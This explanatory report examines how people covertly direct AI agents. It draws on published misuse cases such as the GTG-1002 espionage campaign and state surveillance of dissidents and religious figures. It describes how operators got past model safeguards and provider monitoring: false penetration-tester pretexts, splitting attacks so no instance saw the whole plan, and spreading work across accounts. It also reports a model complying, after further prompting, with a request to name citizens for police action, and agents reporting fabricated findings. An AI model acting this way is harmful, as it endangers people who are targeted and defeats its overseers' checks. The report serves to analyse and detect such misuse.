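# Covert human direction of AI agents: how one person can run many agents unseen, and how it can be detected

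## What covert direction of AI agents means

Covert direction of AI agents means setting AI systems to work towards a goal while hiding who set the goal, or why, from someone who is entitled to know or whom the work affects. It depends on AI agents, which are a fairly new kind of product. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to act on it, an agent can search the web, edit files, send messages and run programs, often for many steps without further instructions from its user. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law review article, compares the older systems to copilots and the newer ones to autopilots. An agent can also hand work to other agents, so there may be several agents between a person and the action that reaches a stranger's inbox or a company's server.

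Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The model receives a task, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and selects the next call, until the task is complete. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test when they selected 30 prominent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A product had to do most of its work without supervision, break a broad goal into its own steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change something in its environment and handle vague requests. Neither definition requires an agent to have its own aims, and Staufer and colleagues note that words such as "choose" are shorthand for computation.

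### A market study with nothing hidden

A manager at a furniture company might want to know whether garden chairs would sell in Poland. The manager types one request to an assistant, which plans the work, splits the question into prices, competitors and import rules, and briefs three other agents, one on each topic. These agents search at the same time and send back their findings, which the assistant combines into a study. Kolt also gives market research as an example of the open-ended goals that people now set for agents.

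The manager is the *director*, the human whose goals the agents serve, whether or not anyone else knows it. The assistant that splits the goal and collects the results is the *orchestrator*. The three agents that take their tasks from the orchestrator rather than a person are *sub-agents*. The company that runs the underlying model and sells access to it is the *provider*. The layers between the manager and the final action, including any human contractors, make up the *chain of assistants*.

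Anthropic's research product works in much the same way. Its lead agent starts three to five sub-agents at once, and Anthropic found that each one needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. In one early run on the semiconductor shortage, short briefs led one sub-agent to explore the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A good brief therefore describes the task in detail, but it doesn't need to include who wants the answer or why. Each sub-agent also has its own context window, the text it works from, which won't contain anything the brief omits unless a search happens to turn it up.

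Authority passes down the chain one link at a time. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its models to behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions a model should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. An orchestrator acts as operator or user for its sub-agents, while whatever they return counts as information and carries no authority. In the market study, the sub-agent on import rules therefore takes instructions from the assistant and may have no information about the manager. Kolt quotes the standard American common-law definition of agency, in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. This loosely describes the manager and the assistant, but it fits the sub-agents less well because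 the manager may not know they exist. Kolt also considers it unsettled whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents at all.

### Hiding one thing at a time

Now suppose the sub-agent that studies competitors writes to Polish shop owners and introduces itself as a student working on a thesis. The shop owners answer questions about their margins that they would not answer for a rival. The manager's role is hidden from the people affected, even if the provider has the manager's real name on file and the agents' instructions spell out the whole plan.

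Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several cases of this kind. Anthropic assigns a GTG number to each group it catches misusing its models. In GTG-54002, a French advertising agency ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. In GTG-84006, people Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts in his name. In GTG-84002, someone Anthropic ties to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and kept the UAE out of both speeches.

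The manager could instead send the shop owners honest letters but reach the model with an access key stolen from another firm. The shop owners would know who is asking, but the provider's records would point to the wrong customer. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacker, GTG-50029, whose software blended the hacker's requests into the traffic of the stolen keys' legitimate owners. Other disguises take less effort. Because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, operators working for Iranian state propaganda bodies signed up with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that mask a user's location). One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake news in bulk rotated through 29 accounts.

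The manager can also deceive the agents themselves. Suppose the manager plans to find suppliers in financial trouble and threaten them. The orchestrator's instructions might mention only a supplier survey, and each sub-agent might look up one harmless fact. Hiding something from an agent means only that the text the model works from omits or misstates it. The people behind GTG-1002, the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), misstated their purpose by posing as security testers and hid the overall attack by splitting it into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

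An operator can use one of these forms of concealment without using the others. The Iranian operators disguised their location at sign-up but named their institutions and roles in conversation with the model. The UAE-linked operator told the model, in a standing file of instructions, that the mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, while the public saw about 300 seemingly unconnected social media accounts. A remedy for one form may therefore do nothing for another. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have corrected a false brief to a sub-agent, and a model that refuses harmful requests does not protect shop owners from a polite letter signed with the wrong name.

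### Why most delegation is not covert

The manager in the original market study also withholds information, having told no competitor about the Polish plan and given the sub-agents no reasons. This is not covert direction in the sense used here, because the competitors have no right to know about the plan, and an agent that reads a public price list doesn't mislead anyone into a decision. Such confidentiality is ordinary in business. The thesis student's letter is covert direction because the shop owners' choice to answer depends on a lie about who is asking.

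It is also ordinary not to tell agents the reasons for their instructions. Under *Claude's Constitution*, a model should generally follow an operator's odd-looking instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. For example, if an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. This is a sensible rule for honest firms, which rarely explain their instructions to staff either. It also gives a dishonest director some room, because a model needs to give very little benefit of the doubt to fulfil a request for one harmless fact.

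Hiding that an agent is an AI system is different from hiding who directs it. Suppose the sub-agent writes to the shop owners in the company's real name but does not mention that it is an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses a nearly identical case. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, yet someone who receives an agent's email may not know. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index do not identify themselves as AI by default, either to users or to third parties. But the shop owners know whose questions they are answering, so the direction is open. Direction is covert if an account is clearly labeled "automated" but its sponsor is secret.

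### When many agents act alike

On 11 September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. An outsider could have explained this in more than one way.

A hidden person may direct all the sites. Anthropic concluded that this was so in GTG-54002, where the sites belonged to a French advertising agency that had registered the domains within ten weeks and run them from shared infrastructure that led back to a single account. Agents do not have to be directed live. In another of Anthropic's cases, GTG-10007, thirteen agents gathered material from websites on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard, but the people who had set up the schedule were still directing them.

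Agents can also coordinate without any human instruction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this of agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026. Somebody assigned those agents their individual tasks, but the joint plan did not come from a person, so an investigator looking for its human author would not find one.

The agents may also have no connection except their model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If ten unrelated publishers ask the same model to rewrite the same news agency story on the same morning, the results may well look like a campaign. It is hard to say how often this happens. Staufer and colleagues catalogued products from public documents and did not run them, so they did not test whether products that share a model behave alike. Still, the shared dependence is reason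 enough to treat similar wording, by itself, as weak evidence of a common director.

Ownership, hosting and payment records are stronger evidence, though they are not always conclusive. The accounts behind GTG-84006 shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they used the same agent platform, with the same written playbook in every workspace, and contained references to approval by a committee. Anthropic considers central tasking likely but says it could not verify the extent of central control. Shared instruction files make such cases harder to interpret than older ones, because people who work from the same file can produce a consistent campaign without meeting or knowing of each other.

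### What the companies' own reports can show

Most of what the public knows about covert direction comes from providers, especially Anthropic. A provider can read the instructions given to its models, and it can see an operation during planning, before any post or email goes out. But it can see only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its report on GTG-1002 and added that the case "likely" reflected how attackers use other companies' models too, though this is a guess. Once an operation is live, Anthropic has to rely on open-source research and data from other companies. It has no access to software that runs on someone else's machines. For example, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban did not affect it.

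The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic describes the September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. It doesn't say how many cases it left out or estimate how many it missed. The sample probably also leans towards careless directors, since many of them typed their employer's name into the conversation. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, made a related point about GTG-1002 in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. She argued that a state group that wanted to stay hidden would have built its own system and avoided a large American provider that was likely to catch it. These reports can therefore show that something has happened, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common, since a longer list may only mean that Anthropic looked harder.

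Sometimes it is unclear even who was behind an operation. Anthropic named the advertising agency in GTG-54002 but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, so any director above the agency remains unknown. The September 2026 report is also sometimes inconsistent about results. Its overview of trends lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case describes delivery as the operator's goal and says that Anthropic cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. The case account is safer to rely on because it is more cautious.

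Critics complain that outsiders cannot check any of this. After the GTG-1002 report, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (addresses, file names, domains) that other defenders could use to recognise the same attacker. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but said it was still unclear how often humans had stepped in and how reliable the agents' output had been. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs and did not want to make them public. In September 2026, a user on X repeated the complaint, writing that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without question, as Combs reported in *AI has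 been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*.

By then the complaint was only partly fair. The September 2026 report lists websites, account names and archived posts for many of its influence cases, and some of its findings have outside support. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip behind a case in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had described one surveillance vendor's product in 2023, three years before Anthropic banned an account it connects with that vendor. An outsider can check that a fake newsroom existed and that its articles appeared together. But the evidence that would show who was directing whom remains with Anthropic: the director's instructions, the model's replies and the account data behind phrases such as "high confidence".

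## How one person runs many agents through layers of assistants

A director who works through agents writes very little of the text that passes along the chain. The orchestrator turns the director's few sentences into a plan and then into briefs, and later turns the sub-agents' findings into a summary that takes a few minutes to read. Every step loses information, mostly about the purpose of the work as instructions pass down and mostly about the evidence as findings pass back up.

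### What each layer receives

In the furniture company's market study, the orchestrator receives the manager's full question about garden chairs, but the sub-agent on import rules receives only a paragraph about tariffs and product standards. That sub-agent might read forty web pages and return one page of findings, and the orchestrator then condenses three such pages into one. The manager reads the result and decides whether to continue. If the manager then asks for a list of possible retailers, the process starts again.

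On projects that last for days, agents also save notes to files that later sessions or other agents can read, because a context window is limited and a new session starts empty. Anthropic found that the Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 used such files to keep target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions, so they could resume a campaign partway through. In a covert operation, these files may be the most complete record of the plan.

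| Layer | What it receives | What it may never receive |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Summaries, recommendations, requests for approval | Most of the raw material, the failed attempts, any sign that a finding is invented |
| Orchestrator | The goal as the director words it, standing instructions, the sub-agents' results | The director's identity, the real purpose, the use of the final product |
| Sub-agent | One task, some tools, a format for the answer | The overall goal, the other sub-agents' tasks, the name of whoever wants the answer |
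| Shared files | Plans, findings, progress notes | Whatever the director keeps off the system |

Many chains also have approval points, where the agents stop until a person responds. A director can put one wherever a mistake would be serious. The manager might let the agents read any public website but insist on approving each email to a retailer. The manager can then control the outcome without following the work, but has to rely on the summary when deciding what to approve. If a sub-agent invents a price and the orchestrator copies it into the summary, the invented price looks just like the real ones.

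### GTG-1002 from target to stolen data

The best-documented chain of this kind is GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some press coverage confused the number of targets with the number of breaches. CyberScoop's article, for example, opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

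People first chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write and run software. They connected it to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model use outside tools. Most of these tools were free programs that professional security testers use every day. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part. Once it existed, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

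The agents then surveyed the computer systems of several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. In one successful intrusion, they mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. In a sample sequence Anthropic published, the agents found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code before the operator had to do anything. The operator then read the findings and the recommendation, and approved the attack.

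Once inside a network, the agents collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Operators reviewed these and authorised access to the more sensitive systems. At one technology company, the agents then queried databases, extracted proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. An operator made the final decision about what to take and keep.

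The agents recorded their progress in structured files throughout the operation, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. The person directing the agents was therefore probably answering to someone else. Klein said that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want, but Anthropic has not named anyone who gave the operators orders.

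Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions. People did the rest, stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter public announcement. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate in the announcement as thousands of requests per second, but corrected it the next day.

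The agents were also unreliable. They reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries.

### Why the pieces looked legitimate

Companies regularly pay security firms to break into their systems and report the weak points, a service known as penetration testing. The testers scan servers, try passwords and write code to exploit flaws, much as GTG-1002's agents did. The owner's permission makes this legal, but it is recorded in a contract and doesn't appear in the code or the network traffic. A model asked to check a password generally cannot verify the contract. The operators took advantage of this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and according to Anthropic they also told Claude that it was an employee of one.

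Because the work was divided, each agent's context lacked facts that might have contradicted this story. An agent scanning one server has nothing in its context about the other 29 organisations, and one extracting a database table may have no information about how anyone got in. Sorting a company's secrets by their value to an intelligence service would look odd in a defensive test, but only to a reader who sees that step next to the others.

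The group also split its attacks across a network of many Anthropic accounts, so someone who reviewed a single account would have seen only a fragment. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, described this in sworn testimony in December 2025, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Each account ran separate instances of the model on parts of the attacks against different targets. Anthropic's monitoring still detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity.

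Anthropic's report is not entirely clear about where the whole plan was kept. Some passages describe Claude as the orchestrator that broke the attack into tasks. In others, the framework's own logic tracks the attack, moves it from one phase to the next and combines the results, while Claude executes individual steps. The difference matters for concealment because a model that has the whole plan in its context may refuse to continue, whereas a conventional program runs as written. If the framework held the plan, the attackers may never have needed to show all of it to any instance of Claude.

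### How many streams one person can supervise

In Anthropic's sample sequence, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network behind it, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. At the upper end of both ranges, each stream of work needs 10 minutes of human attention every 4 hours, so one person could supervise roughly 24 streams in parallel.

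In an 8-hour day, each stream would complete two cycles. The operator would spend all 480 minutes on 48 reviews and get 192 hours of agent work. At the lower ends of the ranges, 1 hour and 2 minutes, the operator could run 30 streams. In the report's second example, agents spend 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and the human spends 5 to 20 minutes, which gives 24 streams at the lower end and 18 at the upper.

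These figures are best read as upper limits, because they hold only if the operator never takes a break and the agents finish one after another. If six streams reach an approval point together, five have to wait. The figures also leave out the work of choosing targets and building the framework, though a group that reuses its framework can spread the work of building it over many attacks.

The larger omission is the time it takes to catch fabricated results, for which Anthropic gives no figure. Testing a password is quick, but an expert could need several hours to establish whether a stolen document is secret or has been on a public website for years. The table below shows how quickly the leverage falls as human time per cycle rises. Only the first row uses Anthropic's example, and the others are illustrations.

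| Human time per 4-hour cycle | Streams one person can supervise |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 12 |
| 40 minutes | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 4 |

False results are common even in good systems. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter who testified alongside Graham before the House Committee on Homeland Security, cited a Stanford study of an AI penetration-testing agent. The agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. At that rate, eight or nine of every 48 reports with one finding each would be false. An operator who approved every report unread would save time but would send agents to work on false leads.

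Anthropic's other estimates also suggest a number lower than 24. Ten minutes is about 4% of a 4-hour cycle, but Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%. If effort means time, that is four to nine hours of agent work for each human hour. Graham's preliminary estimate was that the attackers used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That estimate compares agents with human hackers and doesn't count streams, so the two estimates need not agree. Still, a factor of around ten seems more realistic for this campaign than 24.

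The attackers' schedule also suggests that the agents depended on people. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, and Graham added that the group also stopped for lunch and Chinese national holidays. If the agents had been able to run for long without approval, the activity would probably have continued while the operators were away.

### What outside researchers disputed

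Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Several researchers thought this was exaggerated. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because the phases of a complex attack are difficult to chain without human validation, and she thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the overall account was probably overstated, since state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years.

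Klein conceded to CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator, and said Anthropic had therefore not described it as fully automatic. CyberScoop's reporter counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked the output or sent the model back to work. The details in Anthropic's full report support a more modest description than its headline claim.

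The 80 to 90% figure is harder to assess. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, complained that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. An ordinary network scanner, for example, can probe thousands of addresses without AI. A count of actions would also give far more weight to small, repetitive steps than to a decision such as which ministry to attack. The figure may accurately describe who carried out the steps, but it is a poor measure of control.

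Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, argued in Live Science that the critics had missed what was new and frightening, which was that AI largely coordinated the attacks. He considered the attacks themselves trivial. I think his is the stronger reading for understanding covert direction, because the operator would still have needed far fewer colleagues even if all the techniques were decades old.

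The other dispute was over the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's report. Murray (2025), a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that a recent report on Chinese state hacking from CISA and its foreign partners did include detailed indicators. Murray also suggested that fabricated results might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

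Anthropic responded by sharing indicators privately and giving some further detail. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attribution rested on the network the attackers used to disguise their access, their choice of targets and their working hours. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry for the campaign, but it appears to rest on Anthropic's account and so isn't independent confirmation. In September 2026, Anthropic did publish indicators for several other hacking cases, including internet addresses the attackers had used.

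### How the pattern had spread by September 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It spread partly because attackers no longer have to build everything themselves. Public frameworks such as PentAGI supply much of the same structure, which reduces the human work that Klein had called the hardest part.

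The attackers differed widely in how much they left to the agents. Those who delegated least used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant, to write malware or build phishing kits and surveillance tools. Others had Claude run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. Some used groups of agents that worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. Some agents ran on a schedule with nobody involved, such as the thirteen that collected documents for GTG-10007.

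A single operation could combine several of these arrangements. In GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, people chose the individual targets, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the files of instructions that these workflows followed.

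GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacker who used stolen access keys, is a closer example of one person running many agents than GTG-1002. This person tracked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's handful out of 30, although a political party's website may be much easier to break into than a large technology company.

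The hacker also had sub-agents vet findings from different AI models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, retested its agents' findings to confirm that the access worked before adding them to a report. Such checks could relieve the bottleneck in the leverage calculation, because fewer false results would reach the person at the top. They would help less if the checking agents made the same mistakes as the agents they checked.

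Some directors understood little of what their agents were doing. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. These operators often set a general goal, such as retrieving data from a list of companies, and left the agents to work out how each company's systems were organised. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

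Anthropic found that even in the most automated operations, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the findings. GTG-10007's operators ran automated reconnaissance against governments abroad but did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China. Anthropic cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

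The decisions that people don't delegate to agents can also help investigators. Working hours helped Anthropic attribute GTG-1002, but they become less informative when agents run overnight on a schedule. The choice of targets still reflects what somebody wanted to know or steal, even if that person did little of the work.

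## Gathering intelligence on people and organisations

Much intelligence work consists of collecting what people have written or said, picking out the few who matter and building profiles of them, all without hacking. An officer may then approach one of these people, and someone writes a report for a superior. This has traditionally required a large staff, including translators, analysts and people who speak the target's dialect. In most of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, operators gave much of this work to Claude. People still chose the targets, as they had in GTG-1002, and supplied the access, the money and the power to arrest someone.

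### Collecting the material

Collection seems to have changed least. In GTG-14010, an operator who worked in Chinese monitored Uyghurs in Syria, especially fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The operator used software that ran separately from Claude to extract messages in bulk from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Ordinary programs can copy messages, and somebody presumably had to find and get into the groups first.

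Agents did more of the collecting in GTG-14021, Anthropic's label for three linked operations by people in or near Chinese security bodies. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, with its own reusable instruction files, to query a government surveillance database and to copy material from web pages that someone would otherwise have opened one at a time. The agent could query the database only because the police already had it and gave the agent access.

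### Sorting it

Over 100 chat groups produce far more text than one analyst can read. In GTG-54009, someone at or working for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned structured records of each poster's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding.

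In another case, GTG-34007, an Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts through that analysis. At ten seconds per tweet, one person would need about 431 hours, or nearly eleven 40-hour weeks, to read them all. Claude saved less reading time in GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that scored news coverage by political sensitivity. It processed from 15 to more than 30 foreign articles a day, which one person could read in a morning. Claude mainly saved the work of rewriting them in official terminology and formatting them as government briefings.

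People still decided what the categories meant and which words to use. For example, the operators of GTG-14020, who monitored religious communities, told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, an "evil cult". The confidence ratings in GTG-54009 came from the model, and Anthropic gives no figures on how often they were right. If Claude took a sarcastic post literally, the post's author could end up on the wrong list.

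### Building profiles

The boldest claim about saved labour concerns GTG-14020, an operation that compiled dossiers on religious figures across Asia, including Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of Tibetan exile organisations and an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. One operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese templates with each target's scandals, China-related activities and *zhuashou* ("grab handles"), a Communist Party term for leverage over someone. The operation also collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, and mapped religious buildings, including their floor plans.

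In its overview of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says that this unit once had many teams of analysts and now consists of a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeated this. But Anthropic's account of the case itself contains neither claim, and Anthropic gives no source for them. Even 2,000 investigations a month would be about 90 per working day, so one person reading them all would have about five minutes for each. Unless the office still has a large staff, many of these investigations must be short or go largely unchecked.

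Other evidence suggests that Chinese security work still takes a lot of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme to silence critics at home and abroad. OpenAI inferred from what the user typed that the programme appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of one religious affairs office, because the evidence is indirect and the programme was more about harassment and propaganda than dossiers. But the case is a good reason not to assume that other offices have shrunk in the same way.

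The operator in GTG-14010 wanted the profiles to identify people who might be open to recruitment. Claude turned the chat messages into structured data and picked out people with money troubles, separated families or doubts about their cause. The operator specifically looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic notes that only someone who coordinates with security services inside China can use those relatives as leverage.

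A police academy student in GTG-14021 used Claude to select people for police action. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official Chinese term for suppressing unrest and dissent. But after further prompting, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning, close monitoring and interception before they could file a petition. Police officers would still have had to carry out these measures.

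A model that works from public sources may also fail to find what the operator wants. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two users apparently linked to the Chinese government. One asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and the other asked who funded an X account critical of China. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the petition's organisers or the account's funders.

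### Approaching a target

The operator of GTG-14010 knew no Arabic but spent several days covertly trying to recruit people in Syria who might have access to the Uyghur units. Claude scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for dialect, military terminology and psychological effect. The operator sometimes offered money for reports on the units.

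Claude replaced a translator, a regional specialist and perhaps an experienced colleague who would have reviewed the drafts. The operator could not judge the Arabic and relied on Claude to check its own work, so any mistake it repeated when checking would go unnoticed. The operator still directed the effort and prepared the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer (someone who manages informants). Claude declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. One person could evidently keep up such conversations without speaking the language, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted the offer, so it is unclear whether the conversations produced any informants.

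OpenAI reported a similar use of its models in February 2026. Operators using accounts that probably originated in China had the models draft English emails to state-level US officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The operators wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. OpenAI could see this clue, but the emails' recipients would have seen only the English text.

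The operator of GTG-54009 may have been preparing to approach targets as well. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, and Claude had written posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. An S2T brochure uncovered by Forbidden Stories advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic caught the operation during its pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used these later stages against real targets.

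### Reporting to a superior

Security agencies in GTG-14021 used Claude to draft much of their paperwork. A local state security bureau used it to write daily "situational awareness" briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights organisations, in the government's own templates. The bureau then turned the method into a manual on AI use, with a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The cyber police unit also automated the delivery of daily reports to supervisors.

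Beyond news summaries, the bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and of Oslo Freedom Forum screenings. Anthropic describes this as scouting locations ahead of an operation and considers it the most serious part of GTG-14021, but doesn't report that anyone acted on the information. In one of the three operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, but Anthropic doesn't say which operation.

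Superiors still had to read these reports and decide what to do. Reporting to them can also expose an operation, because an operator who hides from the targets may describe the work openly to a boss, and if a model drafts the report, its provider can read it too. In one influence campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports, which revealed how they thought about operational security.

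### Theft of private information

In two further cases, the operators broke into computer systems to get unpublished information. GTG-20006 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation that mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and drone companies. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, but this may be an undercount because Anthropic also says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

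The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Through a separate platform for stealing cloud email, it took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days analysing it, which revealed the system's design, parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. From a government technology authority in North Africa, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The operators still chose the targets but no longer had to search every mailbox by hand.

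The French-speaking hacker behind GTG-50029 went after European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, student applications, some from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. About 140,000 records from a political campaign platform included people's political opinions.

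With Claude's help, the hacker then built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from other data breaches, including national health identifiers. It matched names and phone numbers across databases, work an analyst would otherwise have had to do. The hacker published the results anonymously on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic calls the hacker a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, and does not mention a superior to whom the hacker reported.

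### Building a surveillance system and operating one

Some users had Claude build intelligence-gathering software for other people to use. The largest such project was Lakana 360 (GTG-50027), a system that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. One component writes a dossier on any phone number without checking for a warrant, although Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records.

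In this case, Claude mostly replaced engineers. Anthropic gives inconsistent accounts of whether Claude also did an analyst's work. According to the case account, the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers on phone numbers, but according to the overview, Claude only designed the software and did not analyse dossiers. The finished platform runs on local models, so the most likely explanation is that Claude wrote the dossier component and a local model writes the dossiers, where Anthropic cannot see them.

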